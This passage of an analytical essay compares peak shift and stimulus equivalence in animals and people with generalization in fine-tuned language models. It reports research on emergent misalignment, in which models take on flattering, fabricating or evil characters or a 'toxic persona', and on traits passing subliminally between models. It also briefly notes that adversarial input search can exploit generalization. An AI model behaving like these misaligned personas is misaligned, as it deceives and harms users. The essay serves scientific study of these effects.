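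Other studies find that trained behavior carries over to new subjects. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers written in a particular character and tested them on subjects outside the training data, including health, careers and car maintenance. Flattering and fabricating characters carried over strongly, and an evil one more weakly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes similar effects to features inside the network, including one for a "toxic persona."

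Psychologists have long known that people generalize between things that look nothing alike. In experiments on stimulus equivalence, a person learns to choose symbol B when shown A, and C when shown B. The person may then match A with C, or C with A, without further training. If one symbol acquires a new function, responses to the others can change too. No gradient based on appearance predicts this, because the symbols are arbitrary. Such a gradient also doesn't predict that people who can put a rule into words can apply it to stimuli far from the trained ones.

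But a correct answer in such a test doesn't prove that the learner has grouped the symbols together, because it may have learned only ordinary associations. In *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations*, Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of network, two of them transformers, on tasks of this type. Some networks scored highly, but only about as well as a simple program that had learned associations between pairs. The program could often find the right symbol by ruling out the wrong ones.

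Surface features still matter in language models. *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes models fine-tuned on number sequences that included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The sequences came from a model that researchers had instructed to be evil. Misalignment appeared when the test prompts were formatted like the training data. A bad character could explain why the answers were harmful, and the similar format would help explain which prompts produced them.

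Traits can even pass from one model to another through data unrelated to the trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that this effect was stronger for some traits than for others and nearly absent in one of the models. A theory of hidden causes would also have to explain these differences.

A defender of gradients can reply that the model's own measure of similarity includes the hidden cause. If old bird names and old-fashioned political opinions activate some of the same features, training on the names will make the opinions more likely. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) supports this idea on a small scale. The networks it studied could infer a hidden cause from its effects in contexts that training hadn't covered, because they had similar internal representations for symbols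 that played the same role. Inferring a cause and generalizing by similarity may therefore be the same process.

Shepard's theory already involves a hidden cause, since the bird in his example tries to infer which class a berry belongs to. But his classes are connected regions of a space defined in advance. A class of "things a nineteenth-century writer would say" is connected only in a space that represents the period of the writing. Distances between prompts alone wouldn't be enough, because the same question about a bird can have an old or a modern answer. The kernel would have to compare prompts together with their answers.

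The reply has no content if researchers can redefine similarity after every surprise. To give it content, they would have to choose one kernel in advance and use it to predict the side effects of many data sets. Its accuracy could then be compared with results from Ye and colleagues, who assembled data sets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. They asked machine learning researchers to predict the changes for 64 of these data sets. The researchers were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and a leading language model was right in 86 percent. These results show that the data can contain clues that experts miss, but they don't show how predictable the effects of ordinary training data are, because Ye and colleagues looked for surprising effects.

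If a kernel had matched the language model's 86 percent, it would have explained much of what now looks weird. But the gradient would then be a claim about similarities inside the network. An observer could no longer use it to predict behavior from how alike two situations seem, so the pigeon's curve would be much less useful as an intuitive guide.

Another experiment could test whether the model generalizes by inferring a broad hidden cause or by more local similarity. Researchers could add modern answers about one unrelated subject, such as sport, to the training set of old bird names. These answers should weaken old-fashioned behavior on every subject if the model has inferred that the writer lives in the nineteenth century, but mainly on sport if it generalizes by local similarity. Betley and colleagues found a similarly broad effect when they added a benign motive to their insecure code,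 but they changed the coding examples themselves rather than adding examples on a separate subject.

### Away from the line between S+ and S−

Hanson's test lights differed from his S+ only in wavelength, but a message to a chatbot can differ from the training examples in subject, tone, language, length and thousands of other ways at once. Peak shift describes how responding changes along the line through the S+ and the S−, and most new inputs are far from that line.

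To see how much this matters, take the network with a Gaussian kernel from the earlier worked example, with a standard deviation σ of 15 units and an S− 10 units from the S+. Its output peaks at 1.33, at a point 8 units beyond the S+. Now let an input also lie h units away from the line, at a right angle to it. Its squared distance from both training stimuli grows by h², so both terms of the output shrink by the same factor:

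f(x, h) = f(x, 0) e^(−h²/2σ²),

where x is the position along the line. The peak stays at the same x but loses height. At 11.4 units from the line it is no higher than the output for the S+, and at 30 units it is only 0.18.

In a space with 1,000 dimensions, a random change is almost entirely perpendicular to any one line. If a new input is 30 units from the S+ in a random direction, it has typically moved only about 1 unit along the line through the S+ and S−, in either direction. That movement changes the output by about 8 percent, while the distance from the line reduces it by 86 percent. Peak shift still occurs, but it has little effect on the output.

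Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model gives a very different response to the same input. In that model, moving at a right angle to the line has no effect, so the response stays close to the one at the S+. To predict the response to most new inputs, a developer needs to know which kind of network they have, and measuring a peak shift along one line wouldn't be enough to find out.

Real training sets partly avoid this problem because they contain many contrasts. Suppose each harmful request differs from a harmless counterpart by 1 unit in a direction common to all pairs, and by 10 units in directions that vary randomly between pairs. With one pair, the cosine between the total difference and the common direction is only 0.10, so the common direction is hard to detect. If we average the differences over 10,000 pairs, the random part shrinks to about 0.1 units and the cosine rises to 0.995. Training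 isn't exactly averaging, but varied examples should similarly help a network find the common direction.

Animals also show peak shift outside the laboratory, even though natural stimuli differ in many ways. Ghirlanda and Enquist mention zebra finches, which learn early in life to recognize the sexes from their parents' appearance. Males later prefer a beak color that is further from their father's than their mother's is. The parents differ in other respects, but a consistent difference in beak color is apparently enough to shift the preference.

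Some new inputs are also chosen or created rather than drawn at random. The best of 1,000 random inputs in the example above would typically lie only about 3 units beyond the S+ along the line, still well short of the peak. A system that can choose or create its own inputs may get much further. An agent can walk past hundreds of ordinary coins to reach the one it values most, and a language model trained on preference pairs writes its own answers, as in the experiment with bold sections. Peak shift is therefore more likely to matter when the system, or a person trying to manipulate it, searches for the input that draws the strongest response.
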